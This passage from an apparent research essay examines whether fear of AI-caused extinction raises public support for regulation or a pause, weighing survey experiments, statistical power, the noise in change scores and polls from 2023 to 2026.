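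The article that raised perceived risk the most also raised support for a pause the most. But the article that raised perceived risk the least raised support for a regulator at least as much as the others did. Johanna attributes this partly to readers of the hope article thinking that regulation would work better.

The expected-loss rule can account for both results, because under it support depends on people's confidence in a measure as well as their estimate of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and thinks a regulator would cut it by a tenth expects a reduction of 1 percentage point. An article that doubles either her estimate or her confidence in the regulator raises that to 2 points. Support for a pause may work differently, because good news about ways of reducing the risk could make stopping seem less necessary. Readers who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause.

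Worry could explain the pause result equally well. Readers who felt more fear were more supportive of both measures, but Johanna randomised only which article people read. People who were already uneasy about AI may have found the article more frightening and been more willing to support a pause.

Johanna asked for people's views only after they had read the article, so the study can compare groups but can't show whether the readers whose estimates rose most also changed their policy views most. Johanna also warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study's summary gives the direction and significance of the policy effects but not their size.

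Hoes and Gilardi ran much larger experiments, in which people saw either no headlines or five headlines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They also raised ratings of immediate harms by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though the evidence for this effect was weak in the third. If a message about extinction makes people think worse of AI in general, a rise in support can't be attributed to the extinction estimate.

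Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment also included a petition for responsible AI development, which people could support and sign, and the second included support for AI governance. The article is about whether talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, and it doesn't report the policy results. But the data are public, so someone could compare the effects on perceived risk and on policy support. Petition signing would be especially useful to look at because it takes slightly more commitment than answering a poll.

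### How far a message moves an estimate

Extinction estimates are hard to change by much. In AI Impacts' informal study *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people estimated the percentage chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or a substantial loss of human power, before and after reading a short argument. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

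One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. It did better at raising estimates than two of the real arguments. The argument from expert opinion, which mentioned a 5% chance of extinction, did worst. A reader suggested that people lowered their estimates towards that figure, which is plausible because the average respondent had started at 24%. In an earlier round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them.

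A shift of 1.3 points would barely change policy support, even if the belief account were true. If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the shift is about 0.05 standard deviations. If each standard deviation increase in estimates raises support by 0.3 standard deviations, support would rise by less than 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers would need more than 60,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that, and about 4,400 in each group even if the message were four times as strong. So when a small experiment finds that estimates rose and support didn't, the most likely reason is that the message was too weak.

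Comparing individuals is harder still, because a change between two answers contains the noise in both. If the reliability of each answer is 0.7 and the two rounds correlate at 0.6, the reliability of the change is

(0.7 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.25

If changes in support were just as noisy, the correlation between the two changes would look only a quarter as strong as it really is. AI Impacts' respondents both raised and lowered their answers more often when they used a slider, probably because they couldn't remember where they had set it. To learn whether the people whose estimates rose most also changed their policy views, researchers should use a strong message and ask about each topic more than once.

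### Support that moves without extinction

Support for drastic limits can rise for reasons unrelated to extinction. In an experiment in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), 29% of the control group wanted a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 38% of people who had read about deceptive uses of AI in campaigns. If the researchers had also asked about extinction, the second group's estimates might well have been higher too, because AI now looked worse to them. Estimates and support would then have risen together without either causing the other.

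Campaigners have started to act on the idea that themes other than extinction work better. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. They argue that reminders of death make people defensive. But they tested whether messages mobilise people, not whether they change people's extinction estimates or views on a pause. The team also comes from campaign and policy organisations, which have a practical interest in finding a message that works.

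Messages that make a danger feel more real don't reliably increase support. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised experiments on risks unrelated to AI extinction. Participants used an AI writing tool to write a story about their own lives after cuts to science funding or after a cyberattack on satellites. The researchers then measured how close the risk felt and what participants thought about policy. The table shows the effects, in standard deviations, compared with people who used the tool to write about something unrelated.

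| Topic | Participants | Rise in how close the risk felt | Rise in policy support | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 1,007 | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.13 |
| Satellite cybersecurity | 894 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Nearly equal rises in closeness came with very different changes in support. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since Ashkinaze and colleagues used new policy items in the second experiment, partly to avoid a ceiling effect. Existing opinions probably matter too. In the science experiment, support rose among people who knew little about the issue and hardly at all among the rest. Public views on AI may have been easier to change in 2023 than they are now that most people have heard the arguments.

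### Comparisons over time

If fear drives support, support for a pause should have grown as fear grew. Four polls allow a rough check:

| Poll | Fear of extinction | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early April 2023 | 46% at least somewhat concerned | 69% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 46% at least somewhat concerned | 61% |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April 2023 | 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years | 51% |
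| Public First, September 2026 | 63% saw at least a moderate risk | 48% |

Between the last two rows, fear rises by 41 points and support falls by 3. If fear made people 30 points more likely to want a pause, a 41-point rise in fear should have added about 12 points to support. Taken at face value, the polls suggest that fear can rise a lot without support rising too.

But much of the rise in fear may not be real. In The Argument's poll of mid-2026, 27% of registered voters called extinction likely, which is much closer to the 22% of 2023 than to Public First's 63%. A rise of about 5 points in fear should add only 1 or 2 points to support, too little for any of these polls to detect. Trippenbach and colleagues also report that concern about losing control of AI stayed at about 60% in various polls up to 2025. Support for a pause is also hard to compare, since it ranged from 51% to 69% within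 a single month of 2023.

The two YouGov polls come closest to a series that repeats both questions. The pause question was identical, and the question on concern was almost the same. Support for a pause fell from 69% to 61% while concern didn't change. The first poll came just after the open letter calling for a pause, and that publicity may have briefly raised support. The second poll asked about a pause only after people had considered nine ways humanity might end, yet it found less support than the first. That is mild evidence against the idea that thinking about extinction makes people want a pause. The polls were only days apart, so they provide no evidence about a long-term trend.

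No pollster appears to have published a longer series that uses the same wording to ask about extinction risk and support for regulation or a pause. The AIMS survey would be a good starting point. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 47.9% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The 2023 supplement also asked about slowing and banning AI, so repeating it with the same wording would show whether fear and support had moved together.

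Surveying the same people twice would be better still. If someone's general dislike of AI stays constant between surveys, it can't explain why their estimate and their support both changed. Researchers would still have to work out which changed first, and a major accident or a presidential speech between the surveys could change both.
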